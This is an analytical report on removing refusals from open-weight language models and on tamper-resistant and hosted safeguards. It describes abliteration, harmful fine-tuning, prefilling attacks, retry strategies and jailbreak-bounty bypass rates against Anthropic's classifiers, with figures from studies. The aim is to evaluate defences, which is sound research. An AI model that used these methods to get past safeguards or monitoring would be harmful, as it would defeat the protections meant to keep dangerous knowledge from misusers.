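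The researchers graded each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They usually tried 40 variants of each method on each model and reported the most harmful result. They excluded any variant that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth, since an incoherent model isn't much use to an attacker.

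Every model reached 0.74 or higher under at least one method. Those with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defences reached between 0.86 and 0.90. An attacker wouldn't have needed to find the most effective method, which averaged 0.84 across the models, because two simpler forms of fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and 0.81.

The result is less general than it sounds. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* says the team tested "21 of the most popular" open-weight models, but these were eight small models, each in a raw and a finished version, plus five variants of one of them with extra defences. The raw versions had not gone through the developer's full refusal training, so they had less of it to remove. Mistral's finished model scored 0.64 before anyone altered it, so its refusals were already weak. None of the 21 has more than 8 billion weights,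 while the largest open-weight models now have a trillion or more.

The researchers also ran brief tests on two bigger models. Qwen3 with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version. Llama-3 with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version. Two models are too few to establish whether size protects against harmful fine-tuning, but these results give no sign that it does.

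The Llama results also show that training a model to be helpful can make it more dangerous once its refusals are removed. After tampering, the post-trained models generally scored slightly higher on harmfulness than the base models. They refused about as often but gave better answers. Qwen3 models showed the opposite pattern, partly because the post-trained versions kept more of their refusals and partly because their harmful answers were lower in quality.

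### Newer and larger models

Refusals are not always harder to remove from newer models than from the ones they replaced. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent models from four families with their predecessors, using edits that target the refusal direction and a method that searches more broadly for changes that remove refusals. The newer OLMo model resisted the edits to the refusal direction, but the newer Mistral Small did not.

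One of the edits to the refusal direction reduced refusals in the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 only when it changed the model's outputs by more than thirty times the study's limit. The model showed no such resistance to the broader search, so a tester who tried only that edit might have wrongly concluded that the model was resistant. The study did not establish why the edit failed.

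Removing refusals took little effort with any of the methods. For models with 22 to 32 billion weights, the search for a suitable edit took a median of 18 minutes on one high-end GPU with the simpler methods and 81 minutes with the broader one.

Refusal is harder to remove from models with around a trillion weights, because it is spread across many more of the network's layers and so is harder to isolate. But researchers have edited Kimi K2, a Chinese model of that size, so that it stopped refusing in one subject area.

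Hardware is a more practical obstacle. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight high-end GPUs, more than most individuals could afford, but their standard software still couldn't remove refusals from the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. They had to write separate code and fine-tune a compressed copy, and they never managed to edit the model directly. An amateur could well have given up when the standard software failed, but a well-funded group probably wouldn't, and others could then use its modified copy.

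### Refusals lost by accident

People also weaken refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sets made models less safe, though to a lesser extent than harmful examples did. A hospital might fine-tune an open-weight model to summarise medical notes and end up with one that more readily answers questions about poisons. If the hospital then offers the model to the public, someone who wants to misuse it can do so without altering it.

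In 2026, Hossain and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning made models more harmful, with little loss of ability. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the harm score averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious changes. The lower score probably overstates the harm from a typical accident, because the researchers again searched for the variant that did the most damage. An honest developer would make one or two attempts without looking for the worst outcome, but might not test the refusals afterwards and so might never notice a smaller loss.

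Such a model may still be able to recognise harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, after harmless fine-tuning, a simple classifier can still identify harmful requests from the model's activations even as its refusals weaken. This fits the evidence that recognition and refusal are separate. It also suggests that a well-meaning developer could restore the refusals with fairly little effort.

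*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes one such repair. Models often refuse substantially fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning for a specialist field. The method takes the refusal direction from the original model and writes it into the weights of the specialised one, with no further training. This could help the hospital in the example, but it would not stop an attacker, who has no reason to apply the repair and could remove it again.

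The study of 21 models implies that organisations that buy or adapt AI need to test the adapted version too, because a safety test of the original download won't show how that version behaves. Hossain argued in the University of Waterloo's announcement that governments need more rigorous assessments when they procure models for health care, education and other public services.

### What stripping costs the model

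Removing refusals can damage a model in ways that multiple-choice tests may miss. Dombrowski and colleagues also asked their models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model grade the written answers. Most of the fine-tuned copies scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals, even though their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions barely changed. A model may still pick the right letter but give a poor explanation, which would matter to an attacker who needs instructions.

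Answer quality fell less in larger models, which contain the most knowledge. When the researchers edited a model's weights directly, the edited copy answered about as well as the original. So poor answers seem to be an avoidable side effect of some removal methods.

An attacker who removes refusals too aggressively can also do far more damage to the model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues looked for the highest harm score without limiting the loss of quality, one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 59% to 18% on the general test. It scored as very harmful on the usual measure because it complied with requests, but it had lost most of the ability that would make its compliance dangerous. Some claims about stripped models may therefore be exaggerated, since a high compliance rate means little unless the researchers also report what the model can still do.

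Even a substantial loss of quality restores little safety, however. If stripping out the refusals destroyed a quarter of the ability of the model in the earlier example, it could do 45% of the dangerous tasks instead of 60%. At 95% compliance it would still do about 43%, 14 times as much as the original with its refusals intact. The attackers in the study of 21 models didn't have to accept so large a loss, since every model reached a high harm score while staying within the limit of one tenth.

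### From compliance to harm

None of these studies measured harm to anyone. The ideal test for Dombrowski and colleagues would have paired realistic dangerous questions with correct answers from experts, but they knew of none, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They instead measured knowledge on harmless questions and compliance on dangerous ones, without checking whether the answers to the dangerous ones were correct. They acknowledge that their result overstates the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

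Real projects also take more than one answer. Suppose an attack requires ten correct pieces of advice, and the model gets each one right with a probability of 57%. If the errors are independent and the attacker can't spot or correct any of them, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.57^10, or about 0.4%. That figure is far too low for a competent attacker, who could ask again, compare answers and look things up. It may be closer to right for a novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

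*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the related criticism that automated tests can't reproduce the back and forth of real misuse, in which people try something, fail and return with a new question. One leading test has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctoral-level training, about the practical knowledge needed in a virology laboratory. Researchers can easily repeat such a test and compare the results across models, but uplift trials come closer to reproducing real misuse.

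How dangerous a model is without its refusals also depends on how capable it is. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it, and the model still did worse than the company's closed model o3 on tests of biological and cyber risk. Removing a weak model's refusals may give an attacker little beyond what a search engine offers. But the leading open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. If a model has serious knowledge of biology or hacking, these studies give little reason to expect ordinary refusal training to keep that knowledge from someone who has the weights.

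## Safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights

Ordinary refusals are easy to remove from released weights, so researchers have looked for safeguards that keep working after someone changes the weights. Some train the model against simulated tampering. Others try to delete dangerous knowledge, keep the model from learning it, or confine it to a part of the model that the developer can remove before release. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning too laborious to be worthwhile. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance by the effort needed to undo a safeguard, usually by counting the fine-tuning steps (small adjustments to the weights) it withstands.

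### Training against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the first prominent defence of this kind for language models. They first gave the 8-billion-weight version of Llama-3 a fragile safeguard that scrambled its activations on text about a weapons-related subject, then strengthened the safeguard with two nested training loops.

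In the inner loop, the developer simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back. In the outer loop, the developer measures how much the attack achieved and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The researchers ran the outer loop 750 times with a variety of simulated attacks. In symbols, they looked for the weights θ that minimise

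λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over attacks. The loss L_TR is low if the attacked copy is still safe. L_retain is low if the original model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text have barely changed. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each loss counts.

Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack may not be feasible, so the researchers treated the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They calculated the correction that would make the attacked copy safer and applied it directly to the original model.

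The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. The researchers had more success rewarding high entropy, which means uncertainty about the next word, than making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible word the same probability. With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in the attack. The model trained to maximize errors produced huge errors for the first few steps of an attack and then quickly recovered.

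The researchers measured the result with a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing gets 25%. The table gives average accuracy on that test after 24 to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, and general knowledge before any attack. RMU is an earlier method that also scrambles activations but includes no training against tampering.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
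|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than RMU, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. After a correction for guessing, the biosecurity version scored about 30% lower than the original model. Few developers would accept that loss in a model that has to compete with others.

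The researchers also used TAR to protect refusals, with much weaker results. After tampering, attackers succeeded with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The model's score for conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its activations on harmful text into noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

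For RepNoise, Qi's team used the same released model, data and code as the original study. They changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled, and ran the attack five times. The original code had switched shuffling off, so every run had been identical. Random variation alone made both defences fail in some runs. Using different training software, or slightly changing the format of the test questions, could also make the defences look much weaker.

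An occasional failure is much more serious than it sounds, because an attacker can keep trying. If a defence holds in 80% of random runs and the runs are independent, an attacker has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting through at least once in five attempts, and about a 99% chance in 20.

According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. A later version of the TAR paper claims hundreds of steps and says the defence is weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that its training did not simulate. In the study of 21 models, none of the five with added defences withstood every attack. Qi and colleagues still think such defences may make attacks harder in some cases.

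### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

Like TAR, the defence SEAM was designed on the assumption that an attacker would fine-tune the model. SEAM arranges the weights so that changes that improve harmful answers are as nearly as possible the opposite of those that improve ordinary answers. An attacker who makes the model more harmful should therefore also make it less capable.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested both defences without fine-tuning in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). They either erased the refusal direction from the weights (abliteration) or began the model's answer with a few compliant words for it to continue. They report that these attacks raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test.

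SEAM did worst. On the 8-billion-weight Llama model, at most 2% of harmful requests succeeded before abliteration and between 73% and 96% succeeded after it. With TAR, the success rate rose from 5% to 26% on one test, from 4% to 62% on another, and only from 29% to 33% on a third, where the safeguard was barely working before abliteration.

Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of up to 96 variants of the edit worked on a given request. This favours the attacker, although ten variants chosen in advance achieved, on average, 85% of the full set's success rate. The figures for TAR depend heavily on the set-up. In a later experiment in the same paper, with the same base model and test, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time instead of 26%. Some of TAR's resistance may also come from damage to the model, which scored 47.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for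 the undefended version.

Kuo and colleagues propose a partial repair called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, ART simulates an attack in an inner loop, but its simulated attacker erases a refusal direction. At each step, the developer finds the layer where the erasure does the most harm, then adjusts the weights to make harmful answers less likely after that erasure.

On a 1-billion-weight Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. On the larger Llama model, ART reduced it from 99% to 65% but gave no protection against fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time. With ART and TAR combined, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. ART also raised the Gemma model's refusals of harmless requests from none to 11%. These defenses are improvements, but the attacks still succeed often enough that an attacker has little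 reason to look for a better method.

### Hiding knowledge and removing it

TAR and SEAM leave most of the model's original knowledge in place. Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals finds nothing useful. In practice, the developer trains the model to do badly on text about the unwanted subject while keeping its performance on everything else.

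A model that does badly on such text may still have the knowledge, because training may have only disrupted how the model retrieves it. To find out, researchers fine-tune the model briefly and measure how quickly the ability returns. If training on a few examples restores knowledge that those examples don't contain, the model must have had it all along.

Most unlearning methods fail this test. In Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments, four methods lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 70.5% to between about 30% and 50%, but the fine-tuning attacks raised it back above 61% for all four. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) notes that suppressed knowledge can return even after further training on unrelated subjects, so a user could restore it by accident.

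Unlearning can also damage useful knowledge. A scientist developing a vaccine and an attacker developing a weapon use many of the same terms, methods and facts. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models therefore represent harmless and dangerous requests in much the same way in their early layers, and differently mainly in the deeper ones. Standard precautions protect general abilities such as trivia and common programming tasks, but not the harmless knowledge closest to the dangerous subject. A model could become much less useful to virologists and still score almost as well on a test of general knowledge.

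### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Because knowledge is hard to remove from a model, a developer can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, is the leading study of this approach. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Casper and colleagues put the computation needed for filtering at less than 1% of that needed to train the model.

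The filter also discarded many harmless documents. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group involved in the work, says in its *Deep Ignorance* blog post that one version of the filter, a blocklist, removed about 10% of the training data. The researchers were surprised that this did little harm to performance on most tests of other knowledge. They concluded that filtering too little is probably a more common problem than filtering too much.

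The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what earlier defences added after training had withstood. Filtering probably takes longer to undo because an attacker has to teach the model the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. An attacker who has the right papers can therefore get help understanding them, though filtering still hinders someone who doesn't know which papers to look for.

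Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found one version ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science or engineering, and less well on narrow scientific topics or on tendencies such as toxic language. It may work poorly for cybersecurity, where attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge. A model might also work out some missing facts from harmless text, and nobody can yet predict when this will happen. Mistakes are expensive, since a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed.

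### The dispute over why filtered models resist

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenges the explanation for *Deep Ignorance*'s results. It argues that how quickly a model relearns something depends both on the information its weights contain and on how they encode its behaviour. Two models that answer every question identically can still respond very differently to fine-tuning.

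Two models can produce identical outputs but differ in how much a fine-tuning step changes them. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input, which is either 1 or −1, by a × b. The attacker wants the output to equal the input. In one version of the model, a is 0 and b is 1. In another, a is 0 and b is 0.1. Both versions always output 0, so their outputs carry no information about the task. But the size of each change to a depends on b. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 1, one fine-tuning step raises a × b to 1 in the first version, which completes the task, but only to 0.01 in the second.

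Large models can be rescaled in a similar way, with some weights increased and others decreased so that the effects cancel out. Rosati and colleagues applied this rescaling to O'Brien's filtered and unfiltered models, then fine-tuned each on biosecurity test questions. The table shows the median time to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions and the average final accuracy on questions held out of training.

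| Model | Updates to reach 60% | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 225 | 42.7% |

The rescaled filtered model learned the training questions as quickly as the unfiltered one, and rescaling alone made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once researchers account for this. They saw a larger change in a small language model after unlearning, where rescaling cut the time to recover the lost ability from 280 steps to 25 in a single comparison.

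That conclusion about filtering goes further than the experiment supports. Even after rescaling, the filtered model scored 6 points lower than the unfiltered one on new questions. With only three runs of each model and a spread of several points between runs, the difference could be due to chance or to missing knowledge. Accuracy on the training questions is a weaker measure, because a model can memorise the answers. The attacks were also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study and used different material. Rosati and colleagues limit the finding to these runs and this budget, and say that filtering and unlearning can still be useful.

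The paper's narrower point is more convincing. Slow recovery doesn't prove that knowledge is missing, and a developer can't guarantee slow recovery by showing that a model contains no information about a subject. Rescaling would not be a defence in itself, since an attacker could reverse it as easily as the developer applied it. The paper is recent, so other groups have had little time to check its results. It also does not contradict the original finding that filtering reduces what a model knows at release.

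### Dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wants to offer virology to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two, which is prohibitively expensive for frontier models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which the company AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic.

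GRAM adds small modules to the layers of the network, one set for each sensitive subject. Part of each layer's output is then a sum:

output = core + m₁ · module₁ + m₂ · module₂ + …

Each m is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 if not. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to its prediction. The training always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. During training on ordinary text, the developer occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it. The developer removes a subject by deleting its module.

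Roland and colleagues measured what remained by comparing each model with one that had trained on all the data. A compute ratio of 0.5 means that the model predicts text on a subject as well as the comparison model did halfway through its training. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 and filtering 0.96 on specialised topics that the models were meant to keep. On a topic that both were meant to lack, they scored 0.61 and 0.65 respectively.

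The researchers then trained models with 800 million weights on general text and a small amount of material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting GRAM's modules removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. An unlearning method they tested for comparison lost most of its effect after fine-tuning. GRAM also produced five versions of the model from one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

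GRAM's most useful advantage over filtering may be that it copes better with badly labelled data, which is the kind developers have. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training text, the compute ratio on subjects the model was meant to lack was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. If unlabelled virology text slips past a filter, the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, much of that learning still seems to end up in the virology module, perhaps because the module already specialises in the subject.

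Before an open release, the developer would delete the dangerous modules, and could keep the full version for vetted users. Merely switching the modules off would achieve nothing, because a user could switch them back on. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic called this research a promising way to make such models safer.

GRAM is still far from practical use. The largest model had 5 billion weights, and the researchers trained only one at that size. They measured how well the models predict text, not how well they help with dangerous tasks. The attacks used about half a million tokens, while those in *Deep Ignorance* used 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues also don't know how GRAM would interact with the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training could mix the core and the modules back together. In addition, no modular design can cleanly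 separate abilities that depend on the same knowledge. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

GRAM has to be in place from the start of training, so it can't help with models that already exist. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* proposes adding new parts to a finished model, moving the hazardous knowledge into them, and detaching them before release. The method then uses a light form of RMU to remove any hazardous knowledge left in the rest of the model. RMU held up poorly in the tests of TAR, so the method's success would have to depend mainly on how much of the knowledge is moved into the new parts.

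### Encrypted and hardware-bound weights

A developer could also try to prevent changes to the weights by encrypting them with a key that works only inside a protected area of particular chips. A customer could then run the model on its own machines but not read or alter the weights. The developer could put filters in the same protected area so that the customer couldn't run the model without them.

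A model whose encrypted weights are bound to hardware is open only in a very limited sense. Researchers could not study its weights and companies could not freely adapt it, which are two of the main reasons for publishing weights. If one person extracted the decrypted weights from one chip and shared them, everyone else could use an unprotected copy, and the developer could not undo the leak by fixing later chips. Binding weights to hardware therefore makes more sense for delivering a closed model to a known customer than for an open release.

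Researchers also use "locking" for methods that leave the weights readable but reshape them to slow fine-tuning. These methods are closer to TAR than to encryption. Rosati's work on rescaling suggests testing whether an attacker can easily undo the reshaping.

### How much resistance would be enough

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200 in computing power. Because the models withstood those steps, a successful attack would need at least that much computing power, plus the attacker's time and skill. Still, $200 is tiny compared with the other costs of a biological weapon.

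Attacks also get cheaper over time. The post uses estimates that computing power gets 1.4 times cheaper each year and that better algorithms cut the amount needed by a factor of three each year, so the cost of an attack falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. If a developer wants an attack to cost at least $10,000 for the next three years and only hardware improves, the attack must cost 10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000, today. If algorithms also improve at the estimated rate, it must cost 10,000 × 4.2³, or about $740,000, which is roughly 3,700 times the $200 figure. According to the post, however, progress in algorithms comes in jumps and may not continue at this rate.

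Larger models may be harder to attack, since each fine-tuning step takes more compute. But they need fewer examples to learn and may be better at filling gaps from related knowledge. Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models recovered less after fine-tuning, relative to models trained on unfiltered data. But they gave the attacker the same amount of data at every model size, so for larger models the attack was smaller relative to the training it had to make up for. In absolute terms, the larger models still did better on the subjects they were supposed to know little about.

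Making a safeguard of this kind harder to remove also stops helping once removal costs more than training a similar model from scratch, because an attacker would do that instead. The cost of training keeps falling, so the post presents safeguards as a way to gain time for other defences. How much time they gain depends on the best-funded attacker, because others can use the copy that attacker has altered.

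### What a convincing test would include

Tests of these safeguards have to cover more than harmful fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper on attacks that need no training, argues that users of a downloaded model can often get what they want with fewer resources by manipulating its prompts or activations. Testers should therefore also try prompt and activation attacks, fine-tuning on harmless data, direct edits to the weights, and combinations of attacks. They should know how the defence works, because a real attacker can read the paper that describes it. Given Rosati's results, they would also need to check whether rescaling the weights makes an attack faster.

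Testers should repeat each attack with random variation and report the worst result as well as the average, because an attacker needs only one attack to work. TAR's average accuracy of 35.2% on the biosecurity questions is a poor guide to how well the few most successful attacks did.

Testers also need to measure what the model can still do, both after the developer adds the defence and after the attack. Otherwise, a defence that ruins the model looks like a success. Multiple-choice questions aren't enough. Qi and colleagues found that scores on the weapons-knowledge test were sometimes unrelated to whether a model had lost the knowledge. For filtered models, testers should also supply relevant documents and see how much the model can do with them. Comparing the defended model with one that never saw the dangerous text would help show whether the defence removes knowledge or hides it.

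Finally, the developer should state what the defence is meant to withstand. Qi and colleagues compare this with the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would give the attacker's budget, data, hardware and skill, and list the kinds of attack the testers tried.

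## What a developer can do while it keeps the weights

A hosted model's refusals don't have to withstand tampering, and the developer can add other safeguards that run on its own computers. All of these safeguards let some harmful requests through, and most also interfere with harmless ones.

### Identity and account checks

Identity checks, which Casper and colleagues mention as one advantage of hosting a model, can stop someone the provider has already banned, and they probably deter people who don't want their name attached to a question about nerve agents. They don't catch someone using a borrowed identity, and they can't show what a person with a clean record plans to do.

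Verifying users is more useful when those who pass get extra access. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company blocked dual-use cybersecurity work on Fable 5, its new public model, and directed security professionals to a verification programme for the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A similar programme gives life scientists looser biology safeguards.

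Applicants have to give personal details and wait for approval, which deters some of them. Anthropic offered rewards in a private competition to break Fable 5's safeguards but received few attempts, partly because of its verification requirements.

### Filters and the model's own refusals

The input filter that reads each request is usually a smaller AI model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters. The company starts with a constitution, as it did when training its assistant, but this one lists what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes thousands of examples of both kinds. Anthropic adds translated, reworded and disguised versions, then fine-tunes a language model to tell the two kinds apart. To cover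 a new danger, the company can rewrite the constitution and retrain the filter.

An input filter catches requests recognisably about a forbidden subject, including many disguised ones. It misses requests that look harmless until the model answers them, and anything its rules don't cover. It also makes every request cost more, because a second model has to read it.

The model's own refusals cover many more subjects and add almost nothing to the running cost. The model can also base a refusal on the whole conversation. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced.

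On Anthropic's standard set of harmful requests, which spans 16 policy areas, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response 97.1% of the time without external filters. Fable 5, the same model with filters, scored 96.9%. The filters made no measurable difference, presumably because they cover only a few of those areas. For most kinds of misuse, the model's training provides nearly all the protection, though it is much less effective against people who have practised getting around it.

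An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. Sharma's version estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the model if the estimate gets too high. This can catch a harmful answer however the user obtained it, but the user keeps any text already shown. The filter also has to be connected properly. In one of Anthropic's tests, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, which at first made it look as if someone had bypassed the whole system.

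### How the filters did in tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of these filters and offered up to $15,000 for a successful method. About 183 actively took part, and the company estimates that they spent 3,200 to 7,400 hours on it. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Such methods worry them most because a novice would need reliable help with most of the steps in making a weapon. No submitted method got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

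The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic in Anthropic's app. The researchers then built a more selective version, aimed at chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of machine-generated attacks, while the model alone blocked 14%. A fixed set of attacks is an easier test, though, than hundreds of people trying to win money. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty on its first generation of classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

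The first filters each saw only part of the exchange, and attackers could make a part look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a single filter that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but cost 50% more, so they put a cheaper filter in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the cheaper filter is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model already computes. It sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the second filter.

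The table shows how testers fared against each system, and each system's cost relative to that of the separate filters. A bypass is serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

| System | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Bypasses per million attempts | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
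| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in cost. If the older filters added about 24% to the cost of running a model, a newer system that costs 3.5% as much adds less than 1%, so a developer has little reason to leave it out.

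The evidence that the final system is safer is weaker, because it rests on a single bypass. At the rate found for the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious bypasses, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The tests also used different questions and rewards. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty found some for the version with two filters, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

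A successful bypass can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a set of hard science questions in normal use, but 32% and 49% under two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a method that weakens the model less.

### How the layers multiply

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed by replaying a sample of the prompts from their contest. Only 16% of the attacks succeeded even against a model with no safety training, because many participants had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers were of little use. Refusal training stopped one in eight of the attacks that would have worked, lowering the success rate to 14%. Adding the input filter stopped 86% of the remainder, lowering the rate to 2%, and adding the output filter stopped 75% of what was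 left, lowering it to 0.5%. Refusal training would stop a larger share of careless requests than of these prompts, which came from people trying to beat the whole system.

Layers are most effective when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a service has three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

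Now suppose that 2% of attacks use a trick that none of the layers can recognise. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 8.2% of the other attacks. The share that gets through is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205, or about 2%.

That is 20 times as many, although no single layer has got worse. Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot would hardly help, because the 2% of attacks that use the shared trick would still get through. If the layers failed independently, a fourth would cut the share of attacks that get through to 0.01%.

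Real layers probably share blind spots. Anthropic made its prototype filters by fine-tuning the same Claude model that they guarded, and trained the input and output filters on examples from the same process. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, a probe's scores were less correlated with a separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a filter also stopped more attacks than combining two filters, even though the second filter used far more compute than the probe. A developer adding another layer may therefore do better with one that works differently and uses little compute than with a stronger version of one it already has.

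### Monitoring and bans

The filters check one exchange or one conversation at a time, whereas monitoring can identify someone who returns every day with a slightly different question about the same toxin. Monitoring can reveal an attack that got past every filter, though perhaps only after the attacker has the answer. It won't reveal a plan that someone has split among several providers, because none of them sees enough of it to become suspicious.

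Monitoring gives users less privacy. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could study attacks and shut them down. The company admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has "real costs for us with customers". A law firm or hospital, for example, may have promised its own clients that nobody else will store their data.

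Bans make the filters more effective by limiting the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, as with the three independent layers, and each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker then has about a 2% chance of succeeding before being banned. If the layers share a blind spot and 2% of attempts succeed, that chance is about 30%. With ten accounts, it rises to about 18% if the layers are independent and 97% if they share the blind spot. Bans therefore work much better when identity checks make new accounts hard to get.

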